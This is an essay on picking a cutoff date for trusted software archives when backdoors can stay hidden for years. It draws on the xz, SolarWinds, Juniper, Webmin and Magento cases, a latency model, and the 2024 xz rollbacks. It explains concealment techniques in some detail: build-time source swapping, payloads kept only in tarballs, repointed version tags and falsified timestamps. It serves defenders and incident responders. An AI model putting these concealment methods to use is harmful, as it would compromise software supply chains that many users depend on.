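# Choosing a trusted cutoff date for archived software when backdoors can lie hidden for years

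## What a cutoff date is supposed to guarantee

A trusted software archive is a store of programs and their source code that an organisation keeps so that it can rebuild its computers after an attack. Its cutoff date is the date after which the keepers admit no code or binaries. The archive may consist of a single snapshot, which is a fixed copy of the software as it stood at one moment, or of pieces from several. The cutoff is meant to exclude anything an attacker planted later. But some backdoors, which are hidden functions deliberately placed to give unauthorised access or control, have gone unnoticed for months or years, so a copy made before an attack was discovered may still date from after the attack began.

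### Who needs an old copy

The owner of an infected laptop can wipe it and install the vendor's current release. This does not work if the intruder has reached the machines the vendor uses to build, sign or distribute the software. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2021), calls it a "software supply chain attack" when someone gets into a vendor's network and alters the product before customers receive it, as happened with SolarWinds.

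In November 2026 an attacker uploaded fake updates for cPGuard, a security suite for Linux web servers, to the maker's update storage. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about 2,950 customer servers installed the update over roughly the next 70 minutes and ran it with full administrator rights. The maker counted about ten hours from the first probe to the fake update, and attributed that speed to attackers' use of AI tools. *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a case in which attackers changed a backup program's update files for only five to ten minutes at a time, so two customers who downloaded "the latest version" on the same day could have received different programs.

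Sometimes nobody can tell whether software was tampered with. *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that hackers reached a Russian developer's build and code-signing servers. No one has confirmed a malicious release, but a valid signature from that firm is now weak evidence that a release is genuine, because the intruders may have been able to make one too.

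The newest copy is the least certain, so the obvious move is to go back to a backup. How far back depends on when the intruder arrived, which can be long before anyone sees damage. In *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, Kovacs (2026) reported in October that attackers had swapped the published binaries of a command-line tool from the hosting company OVHcloud, using a developer's account they had compromised in March. The Free Software Foundation had the same problem in 2003 with the server that distributed its GNU software. In a statement that Help Net Security published as *Statement Regarding GNU FTP Site Hack* (2003), the foundation said that an intruder had probably held the machine since March and that staff noticed only in the last week of July. Files uploaded since early 2003 were the hardest to clear, because the backups from those months might also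 have been bad.

Those operators could at least give dates for the suspect period. So could the FreeBSD operating system project. In a notice in FreeBSD's *svn commit*, the project declined to vouch for any package available between 19 September and 11 November 2012, although it had no evidence of tampering. After a deep compromise by a state, a criminal group or a hostile AI system, it may be impossible to tell when the suspect period began. Choosing the oldest copy doesn't solve this, because that copy is the least usable. It lacks every later repair and may not run on current hardware.

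### From source to installed program

Debian is a Linux distribution, a project that collects programs, builds them and ships them together as an operating system. Debian's *Simple packaging* teaches volunteers the process with a toy program. The program's author writes the source, a few lines of C in a file named hello.c, and packs it into a compressed file, debhello-0.0.tar.gz. This file is the release tarball, the packaged source that a project publishes. A Debian maintainer unpacks the tarball, adds a directory of build instructions and runs a build command. The command starts a compiler, which translates the source into machine code, called the binary, and then wraps the binary in a package, the single file that a user installs. If the program relied on someone else's compression library, that library would be a dependency, with its own author and its own tarball.

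An attacker can add something new at each of these steps. The tarball can differ from the project's public code repository. In the xz backdoor of 2024, the lines that triggered the attack were in the tarball but not in the repository, as Russ Cox recounts in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025). The binary can also differ from the source. Anyone can check for this if the project has a reproducible build, meaning that the same source, tools and settings always produce a bit-for-bit identical binary. An independent builder rebuilds the software on its own machines and publishes the result for comparison.

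A backdoor in the compiler is a worse case. A 1974 US Air Force review of the Multics operating system described a compiler that would insert a backdoor into the programs it translated and into later versions of itself, so that recompiling everything from clean source would not remove it. Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, built one soon afterwards with 99 lines of C and a 20-line script.

Real programs have far more steps than the toy example. Cox, who led development of the Go programming language for more than a decade, counted the steps for Go's own main tool, which uses no outside code: 714 commands, 297 source packages and 3,132 dependency links between them. A comparable utility from Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, draws on 1,581 packages from 137 modules. Different people may have written each module, with different review habits that users can seldom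 find out about. Cox thinks supply-chain security has "no easy answers", and the 1974 review supports this, since it already described most of today's problems.

### Backdoors and vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and usually someone left it there by mistake. Cox distinguishes vulnerabilities from backdoors by intent. Heartbleed, a bug that researchers found in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, was an innocent coding error that made servers send back stray pieces of their memory, sometimes including secret keys. In 2018, researchers found that event-stream, a small JavaScript package, contained disguised code for emptying bitcoin wallets in one particular app. The attacker had gained control of the package by asking the original author whether someone else might take over maintenance.

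Reading the code doesn't always reveal whether someone has tampered with it. Attackers who broke into the network equipment maker Juniper in 2012 replaced some constants in a random number generator, which let them decrypt customers' traffic. The new constants would have looked like ordinary numbers to someone reading the code.

An older copy avoids every backdoor inserted after its date, but it keeps all the accidental vulnerabilities it ever had. The public list of these vulnerabilities grows while the copy is in storage, so Cox recommends checking even unchanged software against the list every day. Waiting does not remove such flaws, and Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* gives the example of Spring4Shell, which was in code already in circulation and would have passed any waiting period. The usual remedy is a backport, a fix written for newer software and applied to an older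 version. But a backport is new code, so the keepers make an exception to their cutoff each time they accept one.

### Four dates

When someone describes a copy of a program as "from 2025", that can refer to any of four dates: when the code was written, when the binary was built, when the archived copy was made and sealed (the capture date), or when a given flaw in the software became public knowledge. The binary may be built much later than the code was written, and the flaw may become public years after the other three dates.

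A file can be much newer than the release date attached to it, as happened with Cemu, a game console emulator. The project published version 2.6 in February 2025. On 7 and 8 May 2026, someone using a long-standing contributor's stolen access deleted the two Linux files from the release page and uploaded backdoored ones under the same names. Datadog Security Labs found in *Backdoored Cemu release linked to TanStack and Mistral supply chain campaign* (2026) that the version label and source code did not change, and that users downloaded the more popular of the two bad files 19,897 times. A rule that admits everything released before 2026 would accept both a copy of "Cemu 2.6 for Linux" captured in April 2026, which is free of this backdoor, and one captured on 10 May, which has it.

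The capture date is the most useful of the three. A binary can't be captured before it is built, or built before its code is written, so if the keepers can prove the capture date, the code must have been written and built by then. An early writing date doesn't limit when the code was built or captured. Tools that enforce cutoffs use different dates. The Python package installer uv has a setting that ignores everything newer than a chosen moment. According to the documentation from Astral, the company that makes uv, the setting compares that moment with each file's upload time rather than the version's official release date, so a file added late to an old release falls outside the cutoff. For one class of components, the update service Dependabot uses an earlier date, that of the underlying code change. Something written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes its seven-day wait, as *package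 managers need to cool down* (2026) points out.

A backdoor also has an insertion date, and the time from insertion to public discovery is its latency. For the Cemu files, the latency was at most a week. A latent backdoor is one that is present but not yet discovered, so the keepers of an archive don't know its insertion date.

### Why age can add trust

A sealed copy stays the same while people continue to examine the same code elsewhere. If an organisation seals a library in 2022 and a researcher finds a backdoor in that version in 2025, the organisation can then discard or repair its copy. If nobody finds one in those three years, the copy deserves somewhat more trust than it did when it was sealed.

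This works only if the examined code and the sealed code are identical, which cryptographic hashes can confirm. A hash is a short number computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. Go's developers run a public database with a hash for every version of every public Go module. Cox notes that people can use the database to confirm that everyone has the same code, but not to determine whether the code deserves trust.

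Programmers already use age this way on a much smaller scale. Many tools now offer a "cooldown", a minimum time that a new version must have been public before the tool will install it. The waits range from two hours for extensions to the VS Code editor to 21 days for automatic upgrades from the security firm Snyk. Debian has long held new uploads for two to ten days before moving them from its "unstable" collection to its "testing" collection. William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in 2025, examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down*.

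That figure is good evidence for waiting a week before installing an update, but poor evidence about how old an archive should be. All ten attacks had been caught, and a backdoor that stays hidden for five years cannot appear in such a sample until those five years have passed. The ten attacks also relied on speed, using a stolen password and a burst of automatic installations, whereas an attacker who wants lasting access has good reason to be patient.

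*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* also objects that waiting protects the people who wait because others install the new version first and suffer for it. The objection is moral, but it has a practical side for archives. Scrutiny adds trust, and time is only a stand-in for it. A library that millions of servers run may get more scrutiny in a month than an obscure one gets in ten years. It is easy to overestimate how much scrutiny even the popular library gets. Cox writes that "almost no one is checking the code" that people download from strangers and put into critical systems.

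### Why age alone proves nothing

The backdoor may be older than the copy. If someone inserted it in 2019, a snapshot from 2021 contains it, and the seal protects it along with everything else. It is hard to know how often this happens. People found the xz backdoor essentially by accident, within weeks of its launch. Cox asks how likely it is that the first major attack on open source software would also be one found by chance so quickly, and suggests that perhaps people were very lucky, or perhaps they have missed other attacks.

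An archived copy may also be newer than its version number suggests. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) records that in March 2026 an attacker with stolen credentials redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, a component that runs a security scanner, to code that steals passwords and keys. Anyone who requested one of those versions by number, even a years-old one, got the new malicious code. Weeks earlier, in another attack on the same scanner's project, an intruder had deleted all its published releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, according to *trivy github repository wiped by ai bot*. A recovery plan that relies on downloading old versions when needed can therefore fail, because attackers can relabel or delete them on the public site.

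The date stamped on a file does not prove its age. After the GNU break-in, developers of the Linux distribution Gentoo had about 90 of the unverified files on their own servers (Gentoo, 2003). One of them, Fred Van Andel, reasoned as an archive keeper would that any file that had arrived before mid-March, when the intruder got in, could count as safe. Georgi Georgiev objected on the Gentoo list that a standard command lets anyone set a file's date to any value. CERT/CC, the incident response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gave users the same warning about timestamps and file sizes. Van Andel's rule was sound, but it needed proof of when the files had arrived.

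### The decision

For one component, the best cutoff date is the date *d* that minimizes *B*(*d*) + *V*(*d*). *B*(*d*) is the probability that the copy from that date contains a latent backdoor, multiplied by the damage the backdoor would do. *V*(*d*) is the work of repairing the copy's known vulnerabilities or the harm from leaving them unrepaired.

Moving *d* earlier lowers *B*, because attackers had less time to insert backdoors and everyone else has had longer to find them, but it generally raises *V*. The keepers can estimate *V* from public lists of flaws, but they must infer *B* from the backdoors that people have found, which are probably the easier ones to find. *B* never reaches zero, however old the copy. The date of a pre-AI snapshot, captured before AI systems could write or insert code of the kind in question, is one candidate for *d*, and both *B* and *V* apply to it as they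 do to any other date.

The archive doesn't need a single cutoff date. A compiler can corrupt everything it compiles and may never touch a network, so a high *B* and a low *V* favor an old copy. A web browser constantly handles hostile input and accumulates known flaws quickly, which favors a recent one. Uv lets users set a separate cutoff for each package. The dates are not fully independent, though, because programs depend on particular versions of one another, and components that are each well chosen may still fail to build or run together.

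## How long known backdoors went unnoticed

To estimate *B*(*d*), the keepers need to know how long backdoors tend to stay hidden. The only direct evidence comes from backdoors that somebody eventually found. Investigators have published detailed chronologies for two, the xz backdoor and the attack on the American software company SolarWinds.

### The xz backdoor

Xz is a compression program with a library called liblzma. On Debian, Fedora and several other Linux distributions, sshd, the program that handles remote logins, loads liblzma, so whoever controls the library can interfere with logins. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces an attacker who used the name Jia Tan through the project's emails and code changes.

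Jia Tan sent a first patch to xz on 29 October 2021, adding a harmless settings file for text editors. A second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. On 7 February 2022 Lasse Collin, the maintainer, merged a commit (a recorded change to the code) by Jia Tan for the first time. That spring Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, both probably fake identities, began complaining on the mailing list about the slow pace and pressing Collin to hand the project over. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

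By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. Collin built version 5.4.1 in January 2023, and Jia Tan built the next release, 5.4.2, on 18 March. Two days later Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from oss-fuzz, a Google service that feeds odd inputs to open source programs to make them fail. In June someone called Hans Jansen contributed a speed-up that the backdoor later used to hook in. Jansen resurfaced in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version and has left no other trace on the internet, though the speed-up itself could have been innocent.

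The hidden payload was added to XZ Utils on 23 February 2024, in binary files disguised as test data. Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 the next day. The script that unpacked the payload was only in the release tarball, as Collin, writing as Larhzu, later confirmed.

The attacker ran into trouble almost at once. Gentoo users saw crashes on the day of the release, apparently because of a bug in Jansen's speed-up rather than the backdoor. Reports of memory errors in Red Hat's distributions began on 4 March, and the backdoor did cause those. Meanwhile, a developer had proposed a routine clean-up of another library that would have defeated the attack by removing the link between liblzma and sshd. On 9 March, Jia Tan published a repaired backdoor in version 5.6.1, with a false explanation of the memory errors.

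Andres Freund, a developer running a pre-release version of Debian, had noticed over several weeks that remote logins were using a lot of processor time. In Freund's message, which Delalande (2024) quoted in full on the oss-security mailing list, one failed login took 0.3 seconds with the clean library and another took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored one. Freund warned Debian privately on 28 March and told the public on 29 March.

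The public warning about the xz backdoor came 35 days after the payload. By then, Jia Tan's first release was a little over a year old, and the first patch was two years and five months old. The 35-day figure is right for the backdoor itself, and the early patches look fine in retrospect. However, someone who distrusts everything the attacker touched needs to count from the first patch, so the choice of which xz version to return to depends on which starting point they use.

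### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. The company's *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May 2021, SolarWinds had found evidence of an earlier start, and it reported that the intruders had been inside its development environment and email for at least nine months before October 2019. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives January 2019 as the earliest date, citing the company's chief executive.

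In January 2021, a cautious customer choosing a cutoff might have picked an Orion release from August 2019, the month before the reported break-in at SolarWinds. Four months later, the customer would have learned from the corrected date that the intruders had already been there for most of that year. Nobody has reported altered code from those months, but the customer's chosen release no longer predated the break-in.

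The attackers ran their first known test on 12 September 2019, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In October, SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers an Orion update that contained the test code, Krebs on Security (2021) reported. The attackers wanted to see whether they could get code into a finished product without anyone noticing. The test worked, and they waited about four months before using the method in earnest.

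*SUNSPOT*, a report by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes the tool that inserted the backdoor into Orion. A timestamp in the tool's file gives its build date as 20 February 2020. The tool checked every second whether the machine had started to compile Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. Before replacing the file, it compared the original's hash with an expected value, because replacing a file that had changed could have broken the build and led developers to investigate. The tool never changed the company's source repository, so a review of the repository would not have found the backdoor.

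The backdoor, SUNBURST, went out in Orion releases between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected release, though SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100. The attackers removed their code from the build environment in June.

The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for another six months. SolarWinds and two outside security companies investigated suspicious activity at one customer but did not identify the cause. SolarWinds missed the backdoor again in a second customer case in November. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) recounts that another security firm, FireEye, detected an intrusion into its own systems that same month. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and CISA issued an emergency directive on 13 December.

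Counting from 20 February, the backdoor went unnoticed for 297 days, just under ten months. By the time it was found, customers had had the trial code for about 14 months, and almost two years had passed since the intruders first entered the company.

Because of the attackers' clean-up in June, a customer who kept updating Orion would have replaced the backdoored component without knowing about it, while an archive that had sealed the April release would still contain it. If FireEye had not caught the intruders, fewer and fewer people would have been running the releases in which the backdoor could be found.

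### Backdoors that lasted longer

Altered constants that let attackers decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers stayed in place for more than three years. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the history from dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the operating system of Juniper's NetScreen devices. The random numbers produced with the attackers' constant looked just as random as before, so no test of the devices could have revealed the change, and someone had to read the code to find it. ScreenOS also contained a second backdoor, a fixed password. Worrall (2015), in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS*, said that an internal code review had found both backdoors and that the second gave administrator access.

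The Juniper backdoor has no clear start date. In October 2008 Juniper switched to Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency. Anyone who knows a particular secret number related to one of Dual EC's constants can predict its output. Juniper used its own constant and has never explained how it generated it. In 2012 attackers replaced that constant with theirs. If somebody also knew the secret behind the original constant, the backdoor went undetected for seven years rather than three, and a customer who went back to a 2011 release would still have been exposed to eavesdropping by whoever knew that secret. Juniper's first repair restored the old constant. The company agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' results.

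Backups can carry a backdoor onto a new server, as happened with Webmin, a tool for administering servers through a web browser. According to the developers' account on the Webmin site, an attacker got into their build server in April 2018 and altered one script. The attacker also set back the file's timestamp, so the change did not show up in comparisons with the Git repository. The developers later overwrote the script with the clean version, but the attacker altered it again in July. In September the developers replaced the server and copied the build directory from backups that still contained the backdoor.

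A researcher demonstrated the hole at the DEF CON hacker conference on 10 August 2019, and the developers heard about it a week later. Joe Cooper, one of the developers, told The Register (*Dear Planet Earth*, 2019) that the main author at first had trouble confirming that the bug was real. They were trying to reproduce it with the code from Git, which did not have the problem.

*Backdoor found in popular ecommerce components* (2025), by the security firm Sansec, describes a fake licence check in 21 add-ons for Magento, a program for running online shops. Attackers had inserted it by breaking into three vendors' download servers. Sansec estimated that 500 to 1,000 shops were running the affected software, and found no abuse before April 2025. One vendor, Meetanshi, confirmed that someone had hacked its server in 2019, according to The Stack's *Dormant software backdoor wakes up puts hundreds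 of ecommerce stores at risk*.

The other case was a module for the Go programming language with a name almost identical to that of BoltDB, a popular database. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes how the attacker hid the backdoor. Go's download service stores a copy of each version the first time anyone requests it, and serves that copy from then on. Once the service had stored the malicious version, the attacker changed the version label on GitHub to point to clean code. The code on GitHub then looked harmless, but anyone who installed the module still got the backdoor. Comparing hashes would not have exposed it, because everyone who installed the module received the same malicious copy.

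| Case | Inserted | Activated | Publicly reported | Latency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper, altered constant | By August 2012 | No known date of use | 17 December 2015 | More than 3 years 3 months | Checkoway and colleagues |
| Juniper, fixed password | By April 2013 | No known date of use | 17 December 2015 | More than 2 years 7 months | Checkoway and colleagues |
| Webmin, first version | April 2018 | Usable from release 1.890, in a default installation | August 2019 | About 16 months | Webmin |
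| Webmin, second version | July 2018 | Usable from release 1.900, if one setting was on | August 2019 | About 13 months | Webmin |
| Magento add-ons | From 2019, in packages published up to 2022 | By 20 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 | Up to 6 years | Sansec |
| Imitation BoltDB module for Go | November 2021 | Whenever a program opened a database with it | 4 February 2025 | More than 3 years 2 months | Boychenko |

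The insertion dates are less certain than the reporting dates. Checkoway and colleagues worked from file dates, release notes and Juniper's website, no two of which agree exactly. The activation column is even less certain, because "no known date of use" may mean either that the attackers never used the backdoor or that they used it without being detected.

The software also varied widely in how much attention it received. An imitation module with few users could easily go unexamined for three years. The Juniper case is more worrying, because the US government used those devices and an accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS. The laboratory did not notice that the random number generator it certified was never running.

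### What a cooldown would have caught

Most of the package attacks of 2026 ended far sooner. The fake cPGuard update spread for about 70 minutes, and the backdoored Cemu files were online for a week at most. A one-week cooldown is often enough against attacks of this kind.

Waiting seven or 21 days before trusting a new release would not have kept out the backdoored xz 5.6.0. It came out on 24 February 2024, so a seven-day wait would have ended on 2 March and a 21-day wait on 16 March, both before the public warning on 29 March. By luck, a 21-day wait would still have been holding back version 5.6.1, which was 20 days old when the warning came.

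Debian's waiting period passed without anyone finding the backdoor in xz 5.6.0. Its maintainers put the package into the unstable collection on 28 February, and it moved to the testing collection six days later, on 5 March. Freund later found the backdoor because he was using the new version and was bothered by a slow login, which someone still waiting to install it could not have noticed.

For SolarWinds, the wait would have had to be much longer. The newest backdoored Orion releases were about six months old when the attack became public, and the oldest about nine. According to FireEye's analysis, which Google Cloud now hosts, the SUNBURST backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation. A company that tested the update on an isolated machine for ten days might have seen nothing, and early installers would have had nothing to warn others about.

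Stretching the rule from weeks to a few months would still have let in every backdoor in the table.

### The cases nobody has found

A cutoff based on the average of the known latencies would be too recent, because the list leaves out every backdoor that is still hidden, a problem statisticians call right truncation. Woodruff's ten attacks were a poor guide for the same reason.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose attackers insert backdoors at a steady rate, and each hidden backdoor has the same chance of discovery every year, so that the true average latency is three years. An analyst lists every backdoor that was inserted in the past five years and has since been found. The list will include about half of the backdoors inserted in that period, and their average latency will be 1.3 years. If the analyst looks back ten years instead, the list will include about 71% of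 them, with an average latency of 1.9 years, which is still well below the true average.

The record of known backdoors is flawed, and its errors don't all lean in the same direction. Freund noticed xz because it was slow, FireEye detected an intrusion into its own network, and Sansec investigated after thieves started to use the Magento backdoor. A backdoor that runs fast and waits for an important occasion would not be noticed in any of these ways. Companies may also find backdoors and remove them quietly. The cases in the table, however, were included because they lasted a long time. They are no more a fair sample than the quick package thefts, so we can infer little about backdoors in general from their average.

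The two groups suggest that there are at least two kinds of backdoor: one that is easy to notice and usually gone within days, and another that can last for years. The longest known example of the second kind stayed hidden for six years, so the maximum is at least that long.

### From latency to the age of a snapshot

Let *S*(*u*) be the chance that a backdoor is still hidden *u* years after its insertion. *S*(0) is 1, and *S*(*u*) falls over time as people find backdoors. Let *r* be the average number of backdoors that attackers insert into the software each year, and let *a* be the age of the snapshot in years.

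A snapshot of age *a* can contain only backdoors inserted at least *a* years ago. Take a short slice of the past, of length d*u*, lying *u* years back. Attackers inserted on average *r* d*u* backdoors during that slice, and a fraction *S*(*u*) of them are still hidden today. Adding up all the slices from *a* backwards gives the average number of latent backdoors in the snapshot:

*N*(*a*) = *r* ∫ₐ^∞ *S*(*u*) d*u*

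If a hidden backdoor has the same chance of discovery every year, *S* is exponential. With a mean latency of *m* years, *S*(*u*) = e^(−*u*/*m*), and the formula becomes

*N*(*a*) = *r* · *m* · e^(−*a*/*m*)

This example assumes *r* = 0.2 new backdoors per year, or one every five years, and *m* = 3 years. Both values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A snapshot made today holds 0.2 × 3 = 0.60 latent backdoors on average. A three-year-old snapshot holds 0.60 × e^(−1) = 0.22, and a six-year-old one holds 0.60 × e^(−2) = 0.08. If insertions are independent, the chance that a snapshot holds at least one latent backdoor is 45% today, 20% at three years and 8% at six. *B*(*d*) uses this probability.

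With these inputs, the figure halves with about every two years of extra age. Going further back and waiting longer have the same effect, so the figure for a snapshot sealed today will fall to 0.22 in three years if people keep examining the same code. An error in *r* has little effect on the choice between dates, since doubling *r* doubles the figure at every age. An error in *m* matters more. If the true mean is six years, the three figures become 1.20, 0.73 and 0.44. Truncation makes an estimate of *m* likely to be too low.

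The formula also assumes that *r* has been constant. If attackers have become more active recently, old snapshots are cleaner than it suggests.

The exponential curve is the most doubtful assumption. It implies that a backdoor hidden for five years is as likely to be discovered in the next year as a new one. That is hard to believe when some attackers are noisy and others are patient. The noisy attackers' backdoors are found early, leaving those that are harder to find, so the chance of discovery falls with time. It falls further as users move to newer versions and stop looking at the old one. Both effects give *S* a heavier tail, meaning that a few very long-lived backdoors account for more of the total hidden time.

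One such curve is *S*(*u*) = 1/(1 + *u*/3)², which also has a mean of three years. Or nine backdoors in ten may follow the original exponential curve, and nobody ever finds the tenth. The sum then needs an endpoint, so the last row of the table is for a 20-year-old program.

| Assumption about latency, with *r* = 0.2 | Age 0 | Age 3 | Age 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 3 years | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
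| Heavier tail, mean 3 years | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| One in ten never found, 20-year-old program | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Going back six years removes 86% of the expected latent backdoors in the first row, 67% in the second and 62% in the third. With the heavier tail, the keepers would need a snapshot about 19 years old to reduce the expected number to 0.08, and a snapshot that old is hardly usable for most purposes.

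Known cases are a poor guide to which row is right. For the first seven and a half years after insertion, the heavier-tailed curve lies below the exponential one. Half of its backdoors are found within 15 months, compared with 25 months for the exponential. An analyst whose oldest case is six years old would see quicker discoveries under the heavier tail and could easily conclude that a younger snapshot was safe enough. The rows differ because of backdoors that stay hidden for longer than anyone has yet observed.

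## Which date to return to: the xz rollbacks of 2024

On 28 and 29 March 2024, Linux distribution maintainers had to choose a cutoff date for xz within hours. They knew that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor, but not everything the payload could do or whether Jia Tan had hidden something else during two years of work on the project. Most went back to an older version, but not all to the same one.

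### The candidates

The latest possible cutoff was 23 February 2024, when the payload was added. The newest stable version before that day was 5.4.6, from January, preceded by 5.4.5 from the previous autumn. A more cautious cutoff was 18 March 2023, the day of Jia Tan's first release, 5.4.2, which would mean returning to Collin's 5.4.1.

Anyone who wanted none of Jia Tan's work had to go back to before the first patch in October 2021. The newest stable version at that time was 5.2.5, and Adélie Linux's *system/xz* gives its release date as 17 March 2020. A cutoff in October 2021 therefore produces code that was already 19 months old, because the keepers can only use versions that the project released.

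### What the distributions chose

openSUSE (2024) rolled xz back on 28 March in Tumbleweed, its continuously updated distribution, and released a new snapshot that it had built "from a safe backup". The replacement had the version number 5.6.1.revertto5.4. SUSE builds its slower-moving products separately, and the malicious file had not reached them.

Debian went back to 5.4.5 on the same day. According to the package's changelog (Debian, 2025), 5.6.1 had arrived only 17 hours earlier. Debian called the replacement 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1 because its tools normally replace an installed version only with a higher-numbered one. One user who looked up the package saw the "5.6.1" and at first missed the rest. An archive keeper who sorted files by version number could make the same mistake and discard the repaired package.

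Debian's developers were not sure that 5.4.5 was safe. In Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, one of them called it an emergency stopgap, because nobody knew everything the payload did or whether earlier versions contained steps towards another backdoor. They discussed going back to 5.4.2 or to 5.4.1, which Debian's stable release already used, but did neither. Debian stayed on 5.4.5 for 11 weeks, then upgraded to 5.6.2, a cleaned release from Collin.

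Gentoo went back further than Debian, although it had less reason to worry. The script that unpacked the payload looked for Debian's and Red Hat's packaging tools, and Gentoo's version of sshd does not normally load liblzma. Sam James, a Gentoo developer, restored 5.4.2 on the evening of 29 March and tracked the decision in a public bug report, *=app-arch/xz-utils-5.6.0, =app-arch/xz-utils-5.6.1* (James, 2024). James chose 5.4.2 because it was the last release that Collin had signed, but knew of no specific fault that made the extra step necessary.

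A user objected that the repository tag for 5.4.2 was Jia Tan's. James replied that Gentoo checks the tarball against Collin's key. Both statements can be true if Collin signed a file that Jia Tan had built. In that case the signature is weaker evidence that the file is safe than it seems, because Collin still trusted Jia Tan at the time. By this reasoning, Gentoo should have gone back one more version, to 5.4.1.

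According to another comment in that thread, Alpine Linux kept 5.6.1 but built it from the code repository instead of the tarball. This left out the lines that triggered the backdoor but kept every change Jia Tan had made to the source.

### The case for removing all of a suspect's work

A Debian bug report, which a user copied into James's thread, argued for going back to before Jia Tan's involvement. It counted at least 750 contributions by Jia Tan, but about 700 of these were all the commits since 7 January 2023, under any name. Jia Tan had direct access to the repository and could have put someone else's name on a commit. Deleting only the commits under Jia Tan's name would therefore not be enough. Going back to a sufficiently early date would also remove any forged ones.

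The report warned mainly of a second, better hidden backdoor. Some of Jia Tan's commits showed a close study of xz's security. Someone with that knowledge could leave what looks like an ordinary memory error and later send a victim a specially made .xz file that exploits it to run code. The report argued that the risk of missing something malicious in any given commit by a known attacker almost certainly outweighs the commit's value.

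Collin soon found a second, smaller piece of sabotage. One of xz's build systems was supposed to check whether it could turn on Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. On 30 March Collin repaired the check, noting that it had never enabled Landlock.

The bug report suggested returning to 5.3.1 and reapplying later security fixes. James pointed out that 5.3.1 was a development release and that only a 5.2 version would do. This was difficult because programs built against a newer liblzma may call functions that an older one lacks. James had done some initial checks of the differences between 5.4 and 5.6, and expected going from 5.4 down to 5.2 to be harder.

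Users of the programming language Julia could choose between two older versions of xz. *PSA*, a notice on the language's forum, explains that Julia's package registry withdrew 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which left 5.4.6 as the default even though Jia Tan had signed it. A contributor then found that Jia Tan's commits began with 5.2.6, which made 5.2.5 the last version without any. The contributor patched 5.2.5, checked both the source and the patch against Collin's key, and published it for anyone who requested that version by number.

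Going back from 5.4.5 to 5.4.1 would have removed most of the suspect work. Debian imported 5.4.1 on 11 January 2023, so it can contain only the 50 or so contributions from before 7 January and any added in the next four days. Going back further to 5.2.5 would remove those too, but that version is nearly three years older and lacks functions that 5.4.1 has. For a distribution with thousands of programs that need liblzma, 5.4.1 looks like the better emergency choice. A small recovery system that only has to unpack files could more easily use 5.2.5.

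Returning to either version of xz leaves the suspect's changes to other projects in place. A commenter in James's thread mentioned a suspicious change by the same account to libarchive, a separate library for reading archive files. The keepers have to look up a suspect's work in every project and may need a different cutoff for each.

The case for removing everything is strongest in the first weeks, before anyone has had time to read the commits. Collin read them and published 5.4.7 and 5.6.2 on 29 May instead of returning to an early version. James reproduced both tarballs and found only minor differences in dates.

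### Why binaries need their own date

Replacing liblzma repaired most programs that use it, because they load the library when they run. It did not change programs compiled on a machine with the bad library installed.

Ubuntu was preparing its 24.04 release, Noble Numbat, at the time. The backdoored xz had only reached "proposed", the area where packages wait before they enter a release. But from 26 February onwards, it was present whenever Ubuntu built a package for amd64, the usual type of PC processor. A developer explains the danger in *What's happening in Noble repositories?*, a thread on Ubuntu's forum. The programs apt and dpkg, which fetch and unpack packages, both use liblzma. The attacker's code could therefore have run on the build machine and altered any package built there, even one whose source was clean and had nothing to do with compression.

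A release manager counted 7,207 packages with amd64 binaries from after that date. The plan was to copy an older, good version of each package into the updates area, delete the suspect binary and then rebuild the package from unchanged source. Canonical announced in *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024) that it would do the rebuilding on newly set-up machines, and moved the beta release from 4 to 11 April. Meanwhile, some programs would not install because they required exact versions of other packages that Ubuntu had just replaced.

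Nobody had found an altered build. By 30 March someone had decrypted the text inside the payload, and it mentioned only sshd. Canonical was guarding against anything the analysts might still have missed, and a week's delay was reasonable for that protection. The rebuild was possible partly because only 31 days had passed since 26 February, so recent good binaries still existed. If the backdoor had stayed hidden for 297 days, as the one in SolarWinds' Orion did, Ubuntu's last good binaries would have been almost ten months old. The compilers would have been equally suspect, so rebuilding with them would have given little assurance.

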